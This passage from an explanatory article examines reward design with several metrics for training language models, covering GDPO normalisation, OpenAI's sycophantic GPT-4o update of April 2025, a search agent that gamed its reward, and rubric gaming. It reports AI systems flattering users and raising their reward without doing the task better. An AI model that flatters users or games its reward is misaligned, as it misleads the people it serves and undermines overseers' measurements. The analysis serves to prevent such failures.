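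The same researchers got mixed results on tool use. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO was more accurate than summing (60.1% against 58.4%) but had a lower format score (68.1% against 76.4%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored higher on both. The evidence doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Even in their own mathematics tests, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

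Jiang and colleagues' alternative, DVAO, multiplies each designer's weight by the metric's spread and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. They present this as a way to emphasise metrics with a stronger signal. The algebra has a simpler description. Multiplying by the spread cancels GDPO's division by it, leaving

Aⱼ = (sⱼ − mean of s) / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ).

DVAO uses GRPO's formula with a different denominator, so it ranks the answers to each question in the same order as the plain weighted sum but makes smaller updates when the metrics disagree. It reached 42.2% and 47.5% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, the best of the methods that used both rewards. If that result holds up, it suggests that the size of the updates was a bigger problem than the rate at which one reward was traded off against the other.

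*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to use separate normalisation on an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. Verma's method is also abbreviated GDPO but is a separate version of the idea. The reward had five components: answer quality, grounding in the retrieved sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions.

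| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Normalised the five components separately | Failed |
| G2 | Used components for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Made the strategy components conditional | Ran out of memory near step 213, without learning |
| G4 | Used a budget for each component's marginal value | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat Verma's earlier agent, which used a single combined reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the components. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to ground its answers well but cost more, so separately normalised rewards push in opposite directions and partly cancel. This fits the conflict between quality and cost, but quality and grounding rise together, so their rewards should reinforce each other. Verma also says that the extra components diluted the signal for correctness. The formula from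 Ichihara and colleagues supports this, since it gives each of five uncorrelated, equally weighted components a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the advantage.

Verma's description of the four runs as "a clean negative" is too strong, because the first two have no recorded scores, the third ended in a memory failure, and the successful agent also used a separate technique to keep its behaviour varied. The runs are better read as a warning against treating minor metrics as equal to the main one. Ichihara and colleagues also note that equal weights after normalisation can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style. In their own test with a quality score and a conflicting length score, normalising each score separately left a Qwen model almost unchanged.

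Later variants build on GDPO but don't settle whether it is better than a sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* adds a factor for how far each reward has saturated, and without that factor its method is the same as GDPO. *CorrGRPO* shows that its correction for correlated rewards can be added to GDPO, but says this shows that the two are compatible, not that there is "a universal additional benefit".

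A designer can also rescale the rewards while keeping the trade-off between them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and spread of each reward once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. The model no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than when each group was normalised separately. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group. However, the measurements can go out of date. Spreads differed between kinds of text, and they warn that this can make training unstable.

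## What has happened in real training runs?

Verma points out that published training results come mostly from runs that worked. Two accounts describe runs that went wrong after developers combined several rewards. OpenAI explained why it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and Verma's 2026 book records the failures of a small search agent.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For each update, OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and tested that. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

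Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The version that did best was known internally as HH.

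| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide | HH was among the top candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
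| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the merits. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

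The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the plan had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow.

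### How harmless changes could add up

OpenAI's first statement after rolling back the GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

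An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new components favours the flattering answer by 0.12. With either component alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Testing the components separately would not reveal the problem. The primary reward stays the same throughout but makes up a smaller share of the total as components are added.

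Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the company's explanation, because raising the weight on user approval has the same effect as lowering all the other weights.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and it has not published the reward weights or a test that removed one change at a time. The public evidence also suggests other causes. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the April update introduced the thumbs signal, as OpenAI says, that signal can only have worsened an existing tendency. Choosing the candidate that users liked best may also have favoured flattery, whatever the reward weights were. OpenAI adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though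 it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. OpenAI needed a complementary metric. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar overlap in another system. The system's developers trained a reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a "love" reaction. They used this reward model both in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and to predict whether a change to the system would improve user satisfaction. Developers can use such a check to tell whether training increased approval, but not whether approval was the right thing to increase.

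OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned testing. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give spot checks more weight, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also said it was revising how it used feedback in the reward to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but gave no figures. OpenAI kept GG as the default for months to preserve the model's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, which replaced GG in August 2025, as less validating.

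The account is reliable enough on the sequence of events, which employees' recollections largely support. The claim about the primary reward signal is much weaker because it rests on the company's own later explanation, which nobody outside can check. OpenAI's files may contain more evidence. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed records on sycophancy and other matters that June.

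### A search agent with five metrics

Verma's search agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Trained only on correctness, it stopped improving and often answered from memory instead of searching. Verma therefore added four components for behaviour:

R = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions.

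F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding compares the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. The penalties cover the number of searches, repeated or similar queries, and badly formed search commands. Verma tracked accuracy separately by exact match, the share of answers that match the reference exactly.

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other signs |
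|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Outputs became too long and were cut off |
| 1,416, after doubling the length limit | Collapsed again | Bad | None given |

Verma calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its reward without doing the task better. In the text, the split between reward and accuracy begins at step 1302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1000. The training score also collapsed at step 1302. Hacking alone does not explain that collapse, because an agent that exploits its reward should keep earning it. The run seems to have had two problems, a decline in accuracy that the reward could have caused and a later breakdown that may have had another cause.

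### Why separate payments allow the decline

In a weighted sum, the agent receives the behaviour rewards whether or not its answer is right. It can therefore increase its total reward by giving up some accuracy if it gains enough from the behaviour rewards. Verma says the agent learned to "search a lot", but the table shows only about one query per question at step 1000. The agent seems instead to have been limiting its searches, which would hurt accuracy on questions that require several facts. When Verma earlier raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on such questions rose by about 15 percentage points.

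Suppose one search finds the right answer to a difficult question 20% of the time, and three searches find it 40% of the time. With weights invented for this example, the four behaviour components add 0.2 to the reward after one search and subtract 0.2 after three.

| Strategy | Chance of a right answer | Behaviour components | Expected weighted sum | Expected gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
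| One search | 20% | +0.2 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Three searches | 40% | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The weighted sum favours the strategy that is right half as often. Grounding does little to prevent this, because a wrong name copied from a retrieved passage still counts as grounded.

The last column uses Verma's replacement, a correctness gate. It multiplies the combined behaviour score B by a number that depends on F1:

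R = F1 + g(F1) × B, where g(F1) = F1 × σ(F1).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a completely wrong answer gets no reward for being efficient or well grounded. This is one form of conditioned reward, in which a component adds to the total only if a more important one has reached a set level.

The agent can still trade correctness for behaviour points under the gate, although Verma argues otherwise. If one search found the right answer 35% of the time instead of 20%, its expected gated reward would be 0.40, against 0.34 for three searches, so the agent would still prefer the less accurate strategy. The gate makes this trade less favourable, which may be what a designer wants when searches cost money. In the same example, cutting all four behaviour weights by more than half would make three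 searches the better strategy even under the plain sum, although Verma says that changing the weights would only move the loophole.

The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that makes fifty repetitive searches and still fails gets 0, the same as one that fails after a single search. Verma's later advice on web agents avoids this problem by keeping penalties for unsafe, invalid and repeated actions even when the task fails. Verma also warns that if almost every answer has an F1 near 0, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing about behaviour.

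A smooth gate is useful because it gives partly correct answers partial credit for behaviour. Verma says it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is no advantage in methods such as GRPO, which use the reward's value but never differentiate it.

### What the ablations found

Verma then ran ablations, which are training runs that each remove or change one part of a design. Four of them tested the reward structure and the training method. The baseline used the gate with Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the model's choices varied during training.

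| Change from the baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rewarded F1 only | Collapsed and made excessive searches; stopped around step 600 |
| Replaced the gate with a plain sum | Survived, but performed worse and declined |
| Removed Clip-Cov | Survived, but progress was erratic and questions needing several searches suffered |
| Used a constant gate | Worst of the four |

Training with the plain sum collapsed in the original run but not in the ablations. Verma concludes that the gate improves learning but is not needed to prevent collapse. This weakens the earlier claim that the reward's structure caused the collapse, especially since Clip-Cov could have kept the ungated run stable. Verma doesn't report how long that run lasted, so it may have ended before step 1302.

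A constant gate is a weighted sum with different behaviour weights. Its poor result suggests that the real gate's benefit did not come only from giving behaviour less weight, but Verma gives no scores for any of the four runs. Verma also calls the constant gate the worst, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the F1-only run.

There is less evidence on individual components. The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

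The F1-only run is still Verma's best evidence for combining metrics. The agent made many more queries than it needed, often near-duplicates, without becoming more accurate. An extra search might help and carried no penalty, so the reward did nothing to discourage it. The cost penalty was meant to discourage extra searches, but the paused ablation would have tested its effect directly.

Verma's explanation for the collapse is that several components push the model in several directions, so some training signal remains when one runs out. In GRPO, if every sampled answer to a question has an F1 of 0, an F1-only reward gives every answer an advantage of 0. A plain sum can still distinguish the answers by their behaviour. This may keep training going, but on those questions the agent learns only how to behave while being wrong, which is the weakness Verma wanted to remove. The gated reward gives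 no signal in that case, though it can still distinguish between answers that are all fully correct, so Verma's explanation accounts for only part of its benefit.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Verma first compared versions of the agent on about 36 questions from each dataset. The best version scored 66.7% on one dataset in that comparison, but only 55.6% when later tested on 500 questions. If the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% came from similarly small tests on six datasets, it would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Two larger evaluations of the best agent gave different averages, 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

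Verma's own formula implies that establishing a five-point difference between two reward designs takes about 16 runs of each, but the book does not report repeated runs for these ablations. It does publish the failures, conflicting scores and unfinished tests, so readers can see where the evidence is weak. They can't do that with OpenAI's account, although it covers a far more widely used system.

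The gated agent also scored below Search-R1, a smaller published agent with 3 billion parameters, averaging 28.2% against 33.9% over six datasets. Search-R1 learned from exact match alone, but it trained on batches about eight times as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards. Search-R1's score does show that a competent search agent can be trained on a single metric.

### When a plain sum works

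Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, also saw training on F1 alone collapse, but in their runs the agents stopped giving answers. A missing answer and a wrong one both scored 0, so the agent had no incentive to keep trying. The researchers subtracted 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered, with no gate. The table shows average exact match over seven datasets.

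| Training reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 28.8% | 39.1% |
| Exact match only | 29.7% | 42.2% |
| F1 with the two penalties | 32.1% | 42.9% |

The penalties stopped the agents from withholding answers and gave the best average at both model sizes, though their lead over exact match was small for the larger model. Exact match alone was also more stable than F1 alone, so having only one metric does not by itself explain a collapse.

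Verma's gate would have disabled the penalty for not answering. An agent that gives no answer has an F1 of 0, so the gate would multiply the penalty by 0 and remove the only difference between a missing answer and a wrong one.

However, adding a correctness reward to another reward does not always protect accuracy. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result, on mathematics problems. A model trained only on those scores almost entirely stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and its accuracy fell by 36.5 percentage points to 4.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers did not help; accuracy was 4.0%.

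These experiments differ in how much the agent can gain from the extra reward components. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the agent avoids both penalties, worth at most 0.2 together, by searching once and giving any answer. After that, only a better answer can raise its reward. Scores for reasoning steps, by contrast, can keep rewarding changes that don't improve the final answer. Verma's grounding and cost components are more like the step scores, because an agent that already searches and answers can still raise its reward by copying more from the retrieved passages or making fewer searches.

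## Which metrics should go into the reward?

Adding a metric to the reward can help or harm, depending on what the system can gain from it. Designers therefore have to choose the metrics before they set any weights.

### From objectives to measures

Shi and Knox suggest listing the task's objectives in plain language and asking why each one matters. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both save time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes both save money, so the designer replaces the four objectives with time and cost. The designer keeps asking why until the answers reveal no more basic objectives. This removes some of the overlap before anyone measures anything.

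Each basic objective then needs a measure. If none exists, Shi and Knox advise splitting the objective into more concrete parts. If a measure is unavailable during training, they substitute something that causes it. If a measure is easy to game, they add others, so that a system can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises starting from the most reliable check the task allows and verifying that any weaker measure tracks success on the real task.

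An example from Shi and Knox shows why that verification matters. They suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) as a measure for minimising collisions. But this measure could penalise a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian more than a car that hits one and slows only slightly.

To remove the remaining overlap, Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measures cause which. A measure counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. If fuel and tolls are the only causes of trip cost, a reward that contains both already covers trip cost, and adding it would count the same money twice. Given the cost of obtaining each measure, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers everything on the designer's list.

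This method can replace outcomes in the reward with their causes. Speed and following distance affect collisions and may be easier to measure, so the easiest set to measure might reward slow driving and large gaps instead of penalising collisions. That reward would have the same fault as the racing reward that kept cars in the middle of the road. The substitution also fails if the graph omits a cause, or if no weighted sum of the causes matches the effect. It seems safest to replace an outcome with its causes only when nobody can measure the outcome.

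Designers can also look for loopholes before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends writing policies by hand that exploit suspected loopholes. For the invented assistant, a script that replies "I do not know, sorry" to every question would take minutes to score. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.2 for politeness. The script's reply would score 0.6 if it got full marks for brevity and politeness, while a correct answer that was long and impolite would score 0.4.

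### Eleven metrics, alone and together

Checks on paper can't show how metrics will interact in training. *CellRFT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest experiment on this. Its models predict how gene activity in a cell changes after a laboratory alters one gene. Metrics for these predictions fall into three categories: whether the average response is right, whether the model identifies the affected genes, and whether the prediction matches the correct alteration better than it matches others. *CellRFT* used 11 of these metrics as rewards. For each alteration, the model generated six sets of 32 cells, and the update favoured sets that scored above the average of the six, as in GRPO.

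They first trained the same starting model on each metric alone and measured the effect on all 11. Every run improved the metric it rewarded, but most made others worse. The contrast was sharpest for recall, the share of truly affected genes that the model marks as affected. A model can raise recall by marking more genes, whether or not they respond. Rewarding the overlap between the predicted and observed lists of affected genes improved all 11 metrics, possibly because extra guesses do less to raise the overlap.

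Yan and colleagues then combined whole categories of metrics. Training on the seven affected-gene metrics made the model worse at telling alterations apart, and training on the three matching metrics lowered recall. Training on both categories improved all 11 metrics, and no other pair of categories did.

They also compared two ways of averaging all 11 rewards. A flat mean gives each metric the same weight. A hierarchical mean averages within each category and then across the three categories, so each category has the same weight however many metrics it contains.

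| Category | Metrics | Share of flat mean | Share of hierarchical mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 1 | 9% | 33% |
| Matching the alteration | 3 | 27% | 33% |
| Affected genes | 7 | 64% | 33% |

The hierarchical mean raised the 11 metrics by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.059 for the flat mean and 0.052 for overlap alone. Yan and colleagues conclude that hierarchical averaging gives a better balance. This result is odd because the average gain is itself a flat mean of the 11 metrics, so a perfect learner trained on the flat mean should have scored highest. The flat reward may be harder to learn from, or its gains may carry over less well to new data. The gap of 0.006 could also be chance, which repeated runs would help test.

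Metrics can overlap, so training on one may also improve others. Training on one well-chosen metric produced 80% of the average gain from training on all 11. Lu and Jiang similarly found that training on accuracy alone also raised clarity. A designer has less reason to add a metric to the reward if it improves without being there.

The interactions also depend on the starting model, so metrics that work together on one model can conflict on another. Yan and colleagues applied the full reward to a second model that had already been trained on additional data. Its affected-gene scores improved, but all three matching metrics fell, one of them from 0.639 to 0.611, even though they were in the reward.

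### A small set that went wrong

Yan and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of rewards. They grouped metrics that had similar effects when used alone as the reward, which gave three groups, one containing only recall. They kept recall and chose the metrics from the other two groups that most improved the other metrics in their group. They also added precision, the share of genes marked as affected that truly are, because training on the other metrics did little to improve it.

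Training on these four metrics raised recall from 0.382 to 0.833, but precision fell below its starting value even though it was also in the reward. When Yan and colleagues removed recall from the reward, training on the other three improved 10 of the 11 metrics.

They describe the failure as consistent with reward hacking, but the weights may explain much of it. They averaged the metrics within each group and then averaged the groups, so recall, the only metric in its group, received a third of the total weight. Precision shared a group and received a sixth. In the full set of 11 metrics, recall had only a twenty-first of the weight, and training went well. The experiment shows that recall was harmful at a large weight, but it doesn't show that recall should be excluded from the reward.

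The metrics for average response and for the direction of gene changes belong to different categories, but training on either had nearly the same effect, so they are close to redundant as rewards. They can still complement each other as checks, because a prediction could get one right and the other wrong.

### Screening for ease of gaming

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, screened their metrics before training language models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of their examples, a man gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correct answers chose the star and invented a reflection in the water to justify it.

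Salimi and colleagues considered seven measures of the reasoning that precedes an answer. They rated each on how well it suited their seven training datasets and how easily a model could raise it by changing its style. They kept two:

- Evidence coverage is the share of details in the question that the reasoning connects to the chosen explanation.
- Directionality is 1 if the reasoning runs from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

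They rejected the backtracking metric, which counts the times a model notices an error and changes course, because a model could make mistakes on purpose to correct them. They also rejected a count of uncertain phrases such as "probably", because a model could raise it by hedging everything.

The final reward was the plain average of correctness, coverage and directionality. The table shows average accuracy on 11 tasks that the models were not trained on.

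| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Correctness and coverage | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and directionality | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| All three | 52.1% | 54.1% |

Adding either measure alone raised accuracy by half a point at most, while adding both raised it by 2.2 and 3.5 points. This is consistent with the two measures being complementary. The accuracy figures are hard to game because they depend only on final answers. Across four models, the full reward beat correctness alone on every task.

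Salimi and colleagues relied on judgement to screen the metrics. They did not report training on the rejected metrics to see whether models would game them. Directionality may also be easier to game than they thought, because the instructions to the language model that scored it list "Given these observations..." as a sign of good reasoning. The model being trained could learn to open with that phrase.

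### Agreement on average, conflict on some prompts

A test for overlap or conflict usually gives one figure for a pair of metrics, which can hide large differences between prompts. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between helpfulness and honesty, but the two disagreed on 24.2% of samples. That is close to the 25% expected if both scores follow a bell curve, because two such scores with correlation ρ rank a random pair of answers in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Even with a correlation of 0.9, they would disagree on 14% of pairs.

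The researchers gave one model a separate output layer for each objective, so they could compare a helpful answer with an honest one. When a user asked how to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpful version wrote a usable script but told the user to install a module that comes with Python. The script also printed the card numbers on the screen. The honest version recorded only the file names and warned against storing the numbers. An equal mixture of the two kept the clear presentation and the safer method, so the objectives complemented each other on this prompt.

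Helpfulness and honesty conflicted when the user asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The helpful answer added speculation about Ronaldo's future, which made it seem more useful but less well supported. The honest answer kept to the supplied passage.

Metrics that are positively correlated on an evaluation set can still move in opposite directions when a model is trained on their sum. Shen, Xia and colleagues trained a model on an equally weighted sum of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which were all positively correlated with one another on the evaluation set. Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.676, but honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146.

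They also built a set of 7,500 answer pairs on which helpfulness and honesty disagreed, and trained an ordinary model with a single output layer to prefer the more helpful answer in some pairs and the more honest one in others. Both scores fell sharply, helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073. A designer should therefore measure agreement between the metrics separately for each kind of prompt, and read some of the prompts where they disagree.

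### Learning how far to trust a hint

Some components measure the outcome the designer wants, and others are hints about how to reach it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the training procedure decide how far to trust the hints. The designer supplies a primary reward r_p, such as 1 for reaching the goal, and an auxiliary reward r_aux that may or may not help. The method, called BARFI, trains the policy on a blend of the two:

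r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a).

Here s is the state, a is the action, and φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are functions that the method learns. Because φ₃ depends on the state, the method can use a hint in some states and ignore it in others.

Learning takes place on two levels. The inner level trains a policy θ(φ, γ) on the blend with discount factor γ. The outer level chooses φ and γ to maximise

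J(θ(φ, γ)) − λγ,

where J is the policy's expected return under the primary reward alone and λ is a constant. A misleading hint lowers J, so the outer level reduces its influence. The term λγ penalises a high discount factor. With a low one, the policy attends mostly to immediate rewards and can do well on the real task only if the blend points to the right action at once. The penalty therefore favours blends that give prompt and useful feedback.

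Retraining the policy after every small change to φ would take too long. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that the policy's average update is zero once inner training has converged. They differentiate that condition to calculate how a small change in φ affects the final policy.

The experiments tested the method on CartPole, where the system balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, and MountainCar, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The hints rewarded following a good policy, following a bad policy or, in MountainCar, moving at high speed.

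| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In CartPole, the plain sum was slightly better with a good hint and useless with a bad one. The row for potential-based shaping provides little evidence about the standard method, which does not allow hints that depend on the action, as these did. Gupta and colleagues therefore used an extension that lacks the standard method's guarantee. Under this extension, two consecutive correct actions earned a small penalty, so good hints failed and the bad one succeeded.

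In a grid task with a misplaced bonus of 50 for entering the central square, the plain sum encouraged the system to keep returning there instead of collecting 100 at the goal. BARFI learned to penalise entering that square.

BARFI depends on a primary reward that already covers everything the designer values. In another test, a simulated runner earned reward for moving forward and received a penalty for the force it used. When Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty, only the two versions of their method still learned to run. The researchers treated the penalty as a hint, but for a robot with a small battery, the force used would matter in itself, and BARFI could override the penalty to gain distance. BARFI also can't be used to set the trade-off between correctness and politeness, because both belong in the primary reward.

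### Metrics kept out of training

Once a metric is in the reward, an increase may mean only that the system has learned to satisfy the metric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends plotting each reward component separately, alongside task metrics that are not in the reward, and calculating how well the reward correlates with those task metrics. It warns that the average reward can rise while the worst 5% of cases get worse, so some of the task metrics should cover bad cases.

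Yan and colleagues kept three metrics out of their reward, two because they were prediction errors with no upper limit and one because it needed comparisons across many alterations. All three improved in the model trained from scratch. In the model with additional earlier training, squared error rose slightly, from 0.0146 to 0.0149, while the other two metrics improved.

A held-out metric is weak evidence if it shares the reward's weaknesses. Salimi and colleagues used the five measures they left out of the reward as held-out checks, and all five rose. Backtracking went from 0.69 to 1.09 instances per answer, and uncertain phrases from 0.87 to 1.37. But all five are counts, which longer reasoning can raise, and a reward for covering every detail encourages longer reasoning. Dividing each count by the length of the reasoning would help separate changes in how the model reasons from changes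 in length. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that language models scored both the rewards and the checks, and they recommend human evaluation.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of three stronger models from different companies, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. The criteria and weights stay the same, so any gap comes from the judging. This comparison cannot detect outcomes that the criteria omit. If no criterion covers flattery, for example, all four judges could give a flattering answer full marks.

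*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps, because gaming begins late in training and a single score at the end can miss the decline. The paper also notes that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes.

A designer can keep a metric out of the reward and still reward the outcome it measures. To reward correctness, for example, a designer can train on one set of tests and hold back another as a check. The second set stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between models. OpenAI's A/B tests lost some of their value as a check because the company used them to choose the version of ChatGPT that users preferred.

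### A new metric for every failure

When a trained system misbehaves, the obvious response is to add a metric that penalises the fault, and sometimes this works. Xu and colleagues added two small penalties that stopped their agents from withholding answers, and Salimi and colleagues gained more from adding two measures than from adding one. Yan and colleagues got a better overall balance with all 11 of their rewards than with their set of three.

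But each added metric can interact with every metric already in the reward. Three metrics form 3 pairs, 11 form 55, and a twelfth would add 11 more. At equal weights, the twelfth would also reduce every other metric's share of the total from 9.1% to 8.3%. Shi and Knox's advice to add measures when one is easy to game therefore has a drawback. In the four-metric experiment, for example, Yan and colleagues added precision to protect a quality that the other metrics neglected, but that quality fell anyway.

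*Rubric Dropout* describes a way to use many criteria while making them harder to exploit. At each training step, it drops a random fraction of the criteria and scores every answer to a question on the rest. A model that has found a phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore can't rely on being rewarded for it. The method doesn't resolve conflicts between two criteria when both are kept.

A designer can also test a new metric by training twice from the same starting model, with and without the metric in the reward, and comparing the results on metrics outside the reward. If adding the metric makes others worse, it can be left out of the reward and still used for evaluation. Sometimes it is better to replace a faulty metric than to add another to offset its flaws. Yan and colleagues' single-metric runs suggest that overlap could replace recall, because rewarding overlap also encouraged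 the model to find the affected genes, and none of the 11 metrics got worse.

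## How should the weights be set?

Most designers set weights by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Methods that adjust the weights during training, such as COVER, still need somebody to choose their targets.

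### Tuning the weights to the training method

A designer who sets weights by trial and error judges them by the policy that one training method produces with them, so the chosen weights may suit the method better than the task. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

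A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true goal is to avoid hunger, or [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked them again. A function's rank at one setting was almost unrelated to its rank at another, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1) of only 0.04 to 0.12. For example, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 13,000 at 0.99.

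Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs can't separate reward functions that perform almost equally well. A comparison of learning algorithms shows how large the noise can be. With the same reward function, one algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over ten runs, and another averaged 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs, the gap remained but narrowed, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

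Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true goal, but 97% of the participants added extra guidance to the reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions ranked the right policy highest. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had failed to specify the task.

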